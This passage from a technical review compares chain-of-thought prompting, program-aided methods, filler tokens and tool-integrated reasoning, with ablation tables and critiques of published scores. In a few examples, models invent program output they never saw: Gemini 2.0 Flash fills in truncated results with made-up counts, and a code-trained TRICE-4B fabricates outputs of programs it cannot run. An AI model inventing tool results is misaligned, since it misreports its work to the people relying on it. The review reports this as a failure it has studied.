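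The correct assignment always scores at least 2 points higher than any other, so a single score that is off by 1 won't change the result, though two such errors in opposite directions can produce a tie. Most of the difficulty in this task is therefore in reading the story, and an interpreter would handle only the easy part. Writing a program might still help indirectly if it makes the model score every person and pair before choosing.

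Later experiments by Sprague and colleagues support the idea that the procedure matters. Without solved examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 48.8% on team allocation with a chain of thought and 55.2% with direct answers. With one solved example, its chain-of-thought score rose to 90.0%, while its direct-answer score barely changed, at 54.4%. Llama 3.1 70B improved in the same way, from 65.2% to 89.2%. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the final step is hard to follow as an instruction but clear in a solved example. The example did not help Qwen 2 72B, which scored 58.0% without it and 56.0% with it.

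Team allocation was the only dataset in the study where adding an exemplar changed the conclusion about whether chain of thought helps. This result shows that a task can seem unsuited to written steps just because the prompt has no example of which steps to write.

### How far the results hold for newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Studies from 2026 cover narrower sets of tasks, but they suggest that the general pattern has lasted better than the individual numbers.

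Written steps can still produce large gains on questions about numerical data. *WearableQA* (2026) tests models on readings from wearable health sensors. Claude Opus 4.6 gained up to 27 points from chain of thought on questions about one signal and up to 14 on questions that combine several. Open-weight models gained only 2 or 3 points on average, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Some of the gain may come from reducing a bias toward one answer letter rather than from better analysis of the data. Llama 3.2 3B chose the same letter in 51% of its direct answers, and chain of thought mostly removed this bias.

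*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that chain of thought had marginal or negative effects on perception tasks involving images, which fits the earlier result on faces.

Newer models can also lose accuracy by reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognising palindromes. With four exemplars, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% with its thinking mode off and 88.6% with it on, a significant difference. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well in both modes. Hybrid models like these may still write out some steps when thinking mode is off.

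Extended thinking helps on some common-sense questions and hurts on others. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that it helps when a model has to infer what a speaker wants beyond the literal meaning of a sentence. It hurts on some trick questions and questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes starts with the right answer and then changes it to a wrong one as it reasons.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links long reasoning to failure on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, so the length was probably part of the cause. The link alone would be weak evidence, because a model may reason longest on the questions that are hardest for it.

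Which tasks need written steps also changes over time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that the most effective chain of thought gets shorter as models become more capable. This is consistent with the growth in direct-answering time horizons described earlier. A problem that needed eight written steps in 2022 may need none now, in which case chain of thought will no longer improve results on it, even though the problem is just as mathematical.

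Recent evidence about programs is more limited. Kutakh's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 indicate that programs no longer have an advantage on grade-school arithmetic, but they don't show whether this is also true of tasks that need long searches or exact calculations with many steps. Models also still have trouble recognising when they need code. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with thinking turned on did a calculation in its reasoning instead of calling its code tool, and reached a confident wrong answer. With thinking off, the same model used the tool correctly.

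## Finding out which part of a strategy causes the gain

Unlike a direct answer, a chain of thought contains a plan and intermediate results, and its extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. A program also contains a plan and extra tokens, but an interpreter computes the results exactly. When one strategy scores higher than another, any of these differences could be the reason.

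Researchers separate the differences by adding conditions that change one component at a time. A test that removes a component is called an ablation.

| Condition | Extra tokens | Written plan | Written intermediate results | Exact calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | No | No | No |
| Filler tokens, then the answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Program, then the model's own answer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
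| Chain of thought | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program run by an interpreter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### PAL without the interpreter

Gao and colleagues tested whether PAL's advantage came from the interpreter or from writing in Python alone. They added the final answer to the end of each exemplar program, so that Codex would write a program and then give the result itself instead of leaving that to the interpreter. In one exemplar, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. The program stores these numbers and adds them in two steps, and the answer, 9, comes after it.

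With this prompt, Codex scored 23.2% on GSM8K, compared with 72.0% for full PAL and 19.7% for direct answering. (The paper's text gives the gain over direct answering as 4.5 points, but the scores in its table differ by 3.5.) Gao and colleagues concluded that models can be excellent at planning a solution but unable to carry it out.

That conclusion is too strong, because the model also does its own calculations in a chain of thought, where it scored 65.6%. The program in this test contains no intermediate results. A line such as `total_received = mom_toys + dad_toys` doesn't include its result, 4, so the model has to do all the arithmetic at once at the end.

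*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on text-davinci-003 and added a condition in which the model traces the program by writing down each variable's value as it changes.

| Condition | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16 |
| Program, then the model's own answer | 22 |
| Program, then the model's own trace and answer | 45 |
| Chain of thought | 63 |
| Program run by an interpreter | 71 |

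Writing down the intermediate results raised the score from 22% to 45%, and replacing the model's trace with an interpreter added another 26 points. Much of the loss in PAL's ablation therefore probably came from the missing intermediate results.

The model's trace still scored 18 points below a chain of thought, although both contain a plan and intermediate results. One possible reason is that the model's training data included far more worked solutions in prose than program traces. Another is that the program is already fixed when the tracing starts, whereas in a chain of thought the model can use each result to choose the next step.

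### One-line programs and meaningless names

The opposite ablation keeps the interpreter but removes the steps. Each exemplar contains a single expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2` for Shawn's toys, instead of a program with several named variables. PAL's score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 47.8%, which is about 18 points below chain-of-thought prompting, even though chain-of-thought has no calculator. The reduced score is still 28 points above direct prompting, although the paper's text describes it as a fall to that level.

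Chen and colleagues ran nearly the same ablation on PoT and got a very similar result on GSM8K. They also tested on two other benchmarks, and tried a version of PoT with variables named a, b and c.

| Codex condition | GSM8K | SVAMP | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PoT | 71.6 | 85.2 | 64.5 |
| PoT with meaningless variable names | 60.2 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| PoT with a single equation | 45.8 | 81.9 | 58.9 |
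| Chain of thought | 63.1 | 76.4 | 40.4 |

PoT can outperform chain-of-thought on two benchmarks for largely different reasons. On GSM8K, generating a single equation scored 17 points below chain-of-thought, so exact calculation did not make up for skipping the intermediate steps. On FinQA, the single equation scored 18.5 points above chain-of-thought, which is about three quarters of PoT's lead. This fits the explanation that chain-of-thought failed on FinQA because the arithmetic was difficult.

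The variable names make no difference to the interpreter, so any effect they have must come from the model's planning. Gao and colleagues replaced PAL's names with single letters, and its GSM8K score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% they used as the chain-of-thought score in this comparison. Adding comments such as "price of each bagel" to the single-letter version raised the score to 69.0%. The model apparently performs better with a written description of what each number stands for, and it matters less whether the description is in a name or a comment.

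The same pattern appeared on Coloured Objects and Date, where PAL's usual prompt has both comments and meaningful names. Removing the comments lowered accuracy slightly, but PAL still did better than chain-of-thought prompting. Removing the names as well made PAL less accurate than chain-of-thought prompting.

These results show that much of PAL's success depends on words, but there is also some evidence that code makes certain steps easier to write. Gao and colleagues compared chains of thought and programs for 20 questions from Coloured Objects, looking for tokens the model had given a low probability. In the chains of thought, these often involved quantities (seven questions), positions such as "right-most" (six) or the names of the objects (six). The right-most object might be "the fifth item on the list" in one chain of thought and "the third item" in another, whereas in code the model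 always wrote `objects[-1]`, with high confidence, which works for a list of any length.

A consistent expression leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes, which might help explain PAL's lead on a task with hardly any arithmetic. But the comparison covers only 20 questions, and a model can also be confident about a wrong step.

### Adding a calculator to the chain of thought

If programs help only because they calculate exactly, adding a calculator to chain-of-thought prompting should close the gap. Chen and colleagues tested this by using software to find the equations in a finished chain of thought and correct their results. Codex's chain-of-thought score on GSM8K rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%, while PoT scored 71.6%. The gain was 0.6 points on SVAMP and zero on AQuA.

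However, the calculator probably missed some errors. Chen and colleagues attribute its small effect to a rigid correction method that catches too few calculations. If the model writes "a third of 132 is 34", for instance, the software has no equation to find. Arithmetic errors therefore lower accuracy on GSM8K by at least the 2.3 points, and may also account for some of the remaining 6.2 points.

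PoT's example of fifty additions assumed 90% accuracy on each, which gives a less than 1% chance of getting them all right. The calculator result suggests a higher accuracy. If a GSM8K question takes four calculations, a rise from 63.1% to 65.4% would mean that the model got about 99.1% of individual calculations right, and at that rate it would get fifty in a row right about 64% of the time. The true rate was probably lower, since the calculator missed some errors, and it would be lower still for large numbers. Even so, 90% looks too low for the small numbers in grade-school problems.

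An interpreter can also help with more than arithmetic. Chen and colleagues sorted the AQuA questions by type and found that PoT's largest gains over chain-of-thought prompting were on linear and polynomial equations, repeated calculations, symbolic problems and combinatorics. The two methods did about equally well on arithmetic, probability and geometry questions.

To solve an equation in prose, the model has to choose each algebraic step and carry it out. In a program, it can write the equation and call SymPy, a Python library, to solve it. Using an interpreter can therefore remove some planning errors as well as calculation errors. This may be why a calculator added nothing on AQuA while programs added 8.8 points, though PoT's extra prompt for choosing an option may also have helped.

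### Separating the plan from its execution

Sprague and colleagues ran the most systematic test of planning and execution, using newer models and five conditions. Two were ordinary few-shot direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting. In the other three, the model first wrote a formal plan, which for mathematics was a Python program. It then answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed the plan to an interpreter to run. In the bakery example, these three conditions would share a program and differ only in how they got from it to the answer, 74.

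The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Direct | Plan, direct answer | CoT | Plan, CoT | Plan, interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 12.5 | 10.6 | 56.2 | 45.0 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 | 19.6 | 86.4 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B | 39.1 | 42.2 | 96.1 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | 32.8 | 39.3 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| GSM-HARD, Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 44.2 |
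| GSM-HARD, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4 | 5.5 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 57.9 |
| GSM-HARD, Llama 3.1 70B | 12.8 | 15.8 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 68.0 |
| GSM-HARD, GPT-4o mini | 12.3 | 17.4 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 70.4 |

On GSM8K, a plan alone hardly helped, changing the direct-answer score by −1.9 to +6.5 points, much as in PAL's ablation on Codex. Working through the plan in steps then added 34 to 59 points. This is the main evidence for Sprague and colleagues' conclusion that written steps mostly help models carry out a solution.

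A plan was necessary for a good score, even though writing one had only a small effect by itself. GPT-4o mini's programs gave the right answer to 90.5% of the GSM8K questions when an interpreter ran them, so most of its plans were correct. But when the model had to answer straight after writing a plan, it got only 39.3% right.

Sprague and colleagues also conclude that an interpreter or other solver beats a chain of thought in most settings. On GSM-HARD, the interpreter beat the ordinary chain of thought by 18 to 26 points for every model, though the faults in the answer key described earlier affect all these scores. But on GSM8K, the ordinary chain of thought beat the interpreter by 1.7 to 6.1 points for three of the four models.

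Part of the reason is that writing the plan in Python lowers accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B had to write a program before its chain of thought, its GSM8K score fell from 86.4% to 78.7%, and running the program in an interpreter recovered only 1.6 points of that loss. The numbers in the problems were small, so the interpreter had few calculation errors to prevent. Crashes don't explain the deficit, because only 1.3% of this model's programs failed to run.

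The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the prompts for the interpreter condition came from PAL and those for the other two planning conditions came from a different paper. The programs may therefore have differed somewhat in quality.

Sprague and colleagues ran the same five conditions on logic questions, where the plan is a set of logical formulas and the solver is the theorem prover Z3. On the simpler deductive questions in the ContextHub benchmark, Llama 3.1 70B scored 50.0% with direct answers, 53.5% with a plan and a direct answer, 67.5% with a chain of thought and 91.7% with the solver. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding a plan raised the direct-answer score from 23.0% to 55.8%, so the finding about plans on GSM8K doesn't hold everywhere.

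On another logic benchmark, FOLIO, GPT-4o mini scored 70.4% with a chain of thought and 62.6% with the solver. The solver score was lower because Z3 couldn't run a quarter of the model's plans, and the experimenters used random guesses as the answers to those questions. If a guess is right one time in three, the model got about 72% of the remaining questions right. This is close to the chain-of-thought score, although the questions it could formalise may have been easier than average.

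### Letting the model run part of the code

Li and colleagues designed Chain of Code for questions that need both exact steps and judgements that are hard to program. The model writes a program that may call functions that don't exist. The interpreter runs the program line by line. When a line fails, the model writes what the variables should be afterwards, and the interpreter continues with those values.

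Their example is to count the fruits in a list of an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The program calls `is_fruit` on each object. Python has no such function, so the model classifies the orange as a fruit and the violin as not a fruit. Python then counts the fruits and returns 7.

Li and colleagues tested the method with text-davinci-003 on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, using three exemplars per task. They divided the tasks into algorithmic ones, such as sorting words, and language tasks, such as detecting sarcasm.

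| Condition | All tasks (%) | Algorithmic (%) | Language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55 | 41 | 67 |
| Chain of thought | 72 | 71 | 74 |
| Code, interpreter only | 48 | 80 | 18 |
| Code, then the model's own answer | 57 | 50 | 63 |
| Code, then the model's own trace and answer | 63 | 58 | 68 |
| Chain of Code | 84 | 95 | 74 |

The 48% for the interpreter alone is not a fair estimate of PAL's score. The programs were written for Chain of Code and often called missing functions, which made them crash when run without the model. The interpreter-only condition scored 0% on 11 of the 23 tasks, including Navigate, a task about following directions that an ordinary program could solve.

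The interpreter alone scored above zero on nine of the eleven algorithmic tasks. On those nine it averaged 98%, against 99% for Chain of Code and 69% for a chain of thought, so the model's simulation of code added almost nothing there. The simulation helped by making code usable on more tasks. On the language tasks as a whole, Chain of Code only matched a chain of thought.

Results differed widely between individual language tasks. In Hyperbaton, the model has to choose the sentence with its adjectives in the correct order. Chain of thought scored 64%. In Chain of Code, the model classified each adjective (as a size or a colour, for example) and the interpreter checked the order, which scored 98%. When the model simulated all of the code itself, it scored 62%. In Ruin Names, the model has to judge whether a small change to a name is funny. Chain of Code scored 55% on this task and direct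 answering 76%.

Another breakdown in the paper suggests that the person who wrote the prompt was a different source of the gain. On five tasks, including word sorting and multi-step arithmetic, the same program works for every question. The exemplars therefore contained the complete solution, and the model only had to copy it and fill in new inputs. Chain of Code averaged 100% on these tasks, compared with 61% for chain of thought. On six other tasks that Python can handle, the model had to write a new program for each question, and Chain of Code led by only about 5 points (89% to 84%).

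Li and colleagues also tested exemplars from unrelated tasks, which show the format but not the solution. With these exemplars, direct answering scored 50%, chain of thought 55% and Chain of Code 61%, so Chain of Code's lead over chain of thought fell from 12 points to 6. The lead was also smaller with a stronger model. Given exemplars from the same task, GPT-4 scored 88% with chain of thought and 91% with Chain of Code.

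### Extra tokens without content

Every condition so far that adds a plan or intermediate results also adds tokens. To find out how much the extra tokens help by themselves, researchers insert text unrelated to the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, which they call filler tokens. The model has to answer immediately after them.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that researchers saw no benefit when they replaced older commercial models' chains of thought with filler periods. Small models could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for a particular kind of task.

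Some newer models benefit without such training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with ten exemplars and the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The filler appeared in every exemplar and after the new question, and the baseline prompt differed only in having no filler. The tasks included multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. They sampled at a temperature of 1 rather than decoding greedily, but each task had 1,000 problems.

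| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The largest gain in the study was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, but it is less reliable. Baherwani and colleagues could insert the filler into most models' responses, but not into Opus 4.6's. They warn that its result may therefore reflect which outputs were included in the comparison.

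Brauer and colleagues found that filler improved the accuracy of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on other kinds of questions. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. When the model had to recall two facts and add them, it gained only 3 points.

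A rival explanation is that the filler only signals that the question is hard or that the answer needs care, and doesn't provide useful computation. The model may respond to this signal as it does to other changes in wording. This explanation gets some support from the fact that the kind of filler matters. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, Baherwani and colleagues found that random numbers and the digits of pi lowered accuracy without exemplars but raised it with ten. For a larger Qwen model, lists of animals or fruits reduced multiplication accuracy to almost zero, because the model abandoned the answer format and wrote long responses.

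Brauer and colleagues provide evidence against the rival explanation that the filler works as a signal. The filler no longer helped when they put it before the question. A signal might still have worked there, but the model could not have used the filler for extra computation on the question, because at each position it can use only the text that comes before.

They also looked at the models' internal states at the filler positions, using a method that converts these states into the tokens they would predict. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, the first fact tended to appear early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing.

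In the strongest test, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the model's internal states at the filler positions from the first question to the second. The first question's answer then rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. Copying the states should have made little difference if the filler were only a general signal, so the filler positions held information about the particular question, and the model used it.

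In one experiment on multiplication without exemplars, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from reading any earlier text, including the question, and the gain from filler remained. The gain therefore can't have come from calculations on the question at those positions. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention, or shifted the position of the answer.

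Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that filler tokens still help much less than a chain of thought on the same problems. The gap may be because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so filler lets it do more calculations in parallel but not more steps in sequence. A result written in a chain of thought is fed back in at the first layer, so the next step can start from it. Filler tokens can't carry a result back because they are the same for every question.

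## Running code repeatedly during the reasoning

PAL's interpreter ran the program only after the model had finished, so the model couldn't react to the output, even if it was an impossible number.

Many current systems give the output back to the model, which can then write more text and more code before it answers. This is tool-integrated reasoning. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, describe it as a loop. At turn $t$, the model $\pi$ writes some text $y_t$ and a program $c_t$, and the code interpreter (CI) returns an output $o_t$:

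$$(y_t, c_t) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, c_{<t}, o_{<t}), \qquad o_t = \text{CI}(c_t)$$

Here $x$ is the question, and $<t$ marks everything from earlier turns. PAL had only one turn. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls PAL's approach "program-delegated" reasoning and the multi-turn approach "iterative code-grounded" reasoning. In the newer systems, the interpreter often keeps its variables between turns, so a later program can build on an earlier one.

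### A failed check and its repair

Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, give an example in which DeepSeek V3 had to write a coherent paragraph of exactly four sentences, ending respectively with the words "walk", "tumbling", "another" and "lunatic". The model drafted the sentences and wrote a program to check them. The program split the paragraph at the full stops, counted the sentences and compared each last word with the required one.

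The second sentence was "The leaves were tumbling down from the trees." The program reported that the sentence ended with "trees" instead of "tumbling". The model read this, changed the sentence to "Down from the trees, the leaves were tumbling" and ran the check again. The paragraph passed, and the model returned it. The exchange took three turns and 850 output tokens.

The only arithmetic the interpreter did here was counting sentences, and it couldn't check whether the paragraph was coherent. The final version received full marks even though it moves from a morning walk to falling leaves, a bird and a man shouting in the street.

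The loop helps only if the model relies on the real output. In another of their examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to find the smallest number base in which more than ten numbers have a certain property. Its first program was correct, but it printed a line for every base, and the system cut the output off after 100 lines. The model then wrote the missing lines itself, with made-up counts, instead of changing the program to print less. Writing them took more than 12,000 of its 16,000 tokens.

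None of the invented counts was above ten, so the model flagged a possible error in its program and rewrote it. The new version did the same calculation but printed only the answer, 211, which was correct. The first program had also been correct, although Zhang, Colas and colleagues present this as a model realising that its code might be wrong.

### Ordinary models with code against reasoning models

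The same paper, from October 2025, tested whether running code repeatedly could make up for not being a reasoning model. It paired four instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, with four reasoning models from the same companies.

The eight tasks included logic puzzles, AIME competition problems, correcting typing errors, answering questions about stories and following detailed writing instructions. The instruction-tuned models could take up to ten turns per question. All models sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

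Each instruction-tuned model was also given two exemplars per task, which it had generated from five training problems. It attempted each problem six times. The researchers kept the best three attempts at each problem and tested each attempt as an exemplar on the other four problems. They then chose the two attempts that helped most, each from a different problem. This took 90 runs per task and did not change the model's weights.

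The table gives average scores over the eight tasks.

| Instruction-tuned model | CoT | Code, no exemplars | Code, two exemplars | Paired reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 47.3 | 67.2 | 54.7 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7 | 48.6 | 63.9 | 53.0 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Thinking) |
| Qwen 3 30B Instruct | 49.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 63.8 (Qwen 3 30B Thinking) |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 29.4 | 35.9 | 53.4 | 48.9 (QwQ 32B) |

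With code and exemplars, three of the four models beat their reasoning counterparts. The largest lead was DeepSeek V3's 12.5 points over R1, which the abstract reports as 22.9%, a relative gain. The averages give more weight to tasks with more questions, and the two instruction-following tasks supply 484 of the 918 questions. If all eight tasks count equally, DeepSeek V3's lead falls to 8 points, but the same three models still outperform their reasoning counterparts.

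The reasoning models averaged 71.8 on AIME, against 48.8 for the models with code and exemplars, although one might have expected code to help most on competition mathematics. The two groups tied on the logic puzzles, and the models with code led on the other six tasks.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the reasoning models had neither the interpreter nor the exemplars. To separate their effects, Zhang, Colas and colleagues chose exemplars for plain chain-of-thought prompting in the same way. With all tasks weighted equally, these exemplars raised DeepSeek V3's average score from 44.7 to 50.1, while exemplars with code raised it to 70.1. Most of its gain therefore depended on code. On typing errors, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82.2 with exemplars alone and 72.4 with exemplars and code. It rarely wrote code on the story questions.

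Access to an interpreter helped little without the exemplars. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers from 1 to 10, using each once, to reach a target. The four models averaged 39.7 with a chain of thought, 31.3 with code and 89.5 with code and exemplars. They could evidently write a suitable search program but usually didn't without the exemplars.

Repetition itself also helped. When the limit rose from two turns to ten, DeepSeek V3's average performance increased by 21% and Gemini's by 15%.

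The models with code wrote fewer tokens than their reasoning counterparts, by 10% for Qwen 3, 43% for DeepSeek, 54% for Qwen 2.5 and 81% for Gemini. They also finished 16% to 47% sooner. The token figures count only output. A model that works in turns also has to read the exemplars and its own earlier messages each time, so the reduction in total computation may be smaller.

### What a tool adds within a token budget

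In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argue, with two proofs, that a code interpreter makes new solutions possible, even though it can only run programs the model has written and the model could in principle work through the same programs in text.

The first uses a function that returns a random string of $m$ bits for each input, which only the tool can look up. A model without the tool has to guess the string. If $y$ is a complete solution that contains it, then

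$$P_{\text{text}}(y) = P_{\text{tool}}(y) \times 2^{-m}$$

With $m = 20$, the model without the tool is about a million times less likely to write the solution. This argument is convincing for tools that provide access to information, such as a private database. It applies less to Python, which mostly does calculations that the model could also do step by step in text.

The second proof deals with those calculations by limiting the number of tokens. Lin and Xu treat two solutions as the same strategy if they use the same core algorithm. A strategy $S$ is feasible for a model $M$ with a budget of $B$ tokens if

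$$\text{there is a } y \in S \text{ with } M(y \mid x) > 0 \text{ and } \text{cost}(y) \le B$$

The token count includes the prompt, the model's output and everything passed to and from the tool. If checking one number in prose takes ten tokens, a budget of 16,384 tokens is enough for about 1,600 numbers. A loop takes a few dozen tokens to write, whether it checks a thousand numbers or ten million. So for any token budget, there is a problem size beyond which checking every number is feasible only with the tool.

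The proof counts tokens but not running time, so a search that would take Python a century still counts as feasible. It also assumes that the prompt, the program and the printed output stay short as the problem grows. A loop over the first ten million numbers meets this assumption, but one of the paper's own examples, a system of a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns, does not unless a file or formula supplies the million coefficients. The proof requires only that the probability of writing the right program be above zero, so the model might almost never write it.

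The theorem is also about which strategies a model can carry out, not which answers it can reach. A model without a tool can't add the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 one by one within its budget, but it can use the formula $n(n+1)/2$ to get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. It needs the tool only when no such shortcut exists or it can't find one.

Lin and Xu tested the idea by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to use Python, rewarding correct answers on 10,000 mathematics problems. They measured pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. This shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, even if it rarely does. Responses were limited to 16,384 tokens.

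| Benchmark | Text, $k=1$ | Python, $k=1$ | Text, $k=256$ | Python, $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME25 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 (hard olympiad problems) | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

At 256 attempts, the differences on the two AIME tests are only two and three problems out of 30. Since AIME answers have at most three digits, 256 random guesses would include the correct one about 23% of the time. On the larger benchmark, which is better evidence, the model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems that the text model never solved in 256 attempts, while the reverse was true of 1.8%.

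Some of this gap may come from training. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only copy with the same method, but they label the text model in this comparison only as Qwen3 8B. If that was the original model, the two models differ in both training and access to the tool.

### More searching than arithmetic

Lin and Xu found that a Python interpreter helps even on problems that depend on mathematical insight, which suggests that it is more than a calculator. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each Omni-MATH problem could be solved by a standard algorithm. Python helped most on the problems with high ratings, but it still raised pass@256 by about 9 points on those with the lowest.

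In one problem, a polygon has $m$ sides of one length and $n$ sides of another, and its corners lie on a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The task is to count the pairs $(m, n)$, with $m$ and $n$ up to 100, for which such a polygon exists. The model first reduced the geometry to a single equation, which it could not solve algebraically. It then wrote a loop that checked whether the equation had a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs, and counted 940 that did.

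Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, trained two Qwen3 reasoning models to use Python throughout their reasoning, producing TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B. They had another model classify the main purpose of the code in the problems TRICE-30B solved. The main purpose was more often exploration, such as working out small cases to find a pattern or searching through many possibilities, than exact arithmetic. The classification covers only solved problems and gives each solution a single purpose, so it could miss routine calculations along the way.

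One example shows why it matters when the code runs. The task is to count the possible necklaces of 16 red or blue beads that never have three of the same colour in a row, where rotating or flipping a necklace doesn't make a new one. The original Qwen3 model did the counting in text and got 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be right because it isn't a whole number. It then ran a single program at the end, which used the same wrong counts and rounded the result down, so the model answered 75.

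TRICE-30B used the same formula but had Python count the colourings at each step, and got 2816/32 = 88. It then listed all 2,206 valid colourings and grouped those that were the same necklace, which also gave 88. The second method was a real check because it didn't reuse the first method's counts.

In *Code2Math* (2026), a Gemini model made 646 Python calls while inventing new mathematics problems. Of these calls, 43.3% searched for constructions, counterexamples or suitable parameters, and 34.2% checked results. Inventing a problem probably takes more searching than answering one, so these shares may not apply to benchmarks.

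The purpose of running code also depends on the questions. In *AIR* (2026), a paper about a model that reasons over images, the code in successful cases mostly calculated averages, square roots and products.

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked for behaviors that distinguish models that use code well from those that use it poorly. On a set of symbolic puzzles, Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%. Based on another model's classification of the responses, Qwen3-8B switched approaches in 44% of its responses, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two, and checked its results in at least 96% of them.

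Three models are too few to show that these habits cause better scores. Training on examples of the habits gave mixed results. After reinforcement learning, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 44.7 to 49.5 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 74.0 to 65.6.

### Scores with and without tools

In 2022, researchers could compare prose with programs by changing the prompt. A reasoning model, however, writes a chain of thought whether or not it also runs programs. Developers therefore often report one score without tools, which measures chain of thought alone, and one with tools, which measures chain of thought and programs together. Neither score corresponds to PAL, in which the program replaced the prose.

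The TRICE paper reports scores with and without Python. On AIME 2025, TRICE-30B scored 89.2% without Python and 99.2% with it. On APEX 2025, a set of very hard olympiad problems, it scored 0% without Python and 16.7% with it. For BeyondAIME, another set of competition problems, the paper also includes scores from before the training.

| Model | No tool | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (before training) | 54.3 | 50.3 |
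| TRICE-4B | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking (before training) | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| TRICE-30B | 71.0 | 82.5 |

Before the training, access to Python lowered both scores, although the models hardly ever used it. The 30B model lost 8 points. A prompt that offers a tool can disrupt a model's reasoning, even though the model could in theory ignore the tool and do everything it could do without one.

The table also shows how easy it is to confuse the effects of training and tools. Cheng and colleagues report an average gain of 14.8 points for the 30B model, but this compares TRICE-30B with Python to the original model without it. On the same averages, Python added 9.1 points to TRICE-30B's score, and the other 5.7 came from the training.

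Training can also distort a model's score without tools. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 4B model only on solutions that used code, its BeyondAIME score without Python fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model kept writing programs it couldn't run, made up their outputs, and often continued until it reached the token limit. A large gap between such a model's scores with and without Python would partly reflect damage to its chain of thought. Adding solutions without code to the training data brought the score without Python back up to 49.0%.

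For commercial models, "tools" often means more than an interpreter. The online summary *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them on the benchmark of that name, which has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. With tools, the model could run code, search the web, open pages and use up to three million tokens, with its earlier work condensed every 50,000. The 7.9-point gain could come from any of these. To limit cheating, the evaluators blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had taken it from one.

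Comparisons between companies have the same problem. The software company Vellum lists scores for this exam in which Claude Fable 5.1 gets 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra gets 57.2%. If the companies used different tools or limits, part of that gap comes from the test setup rather than the models.

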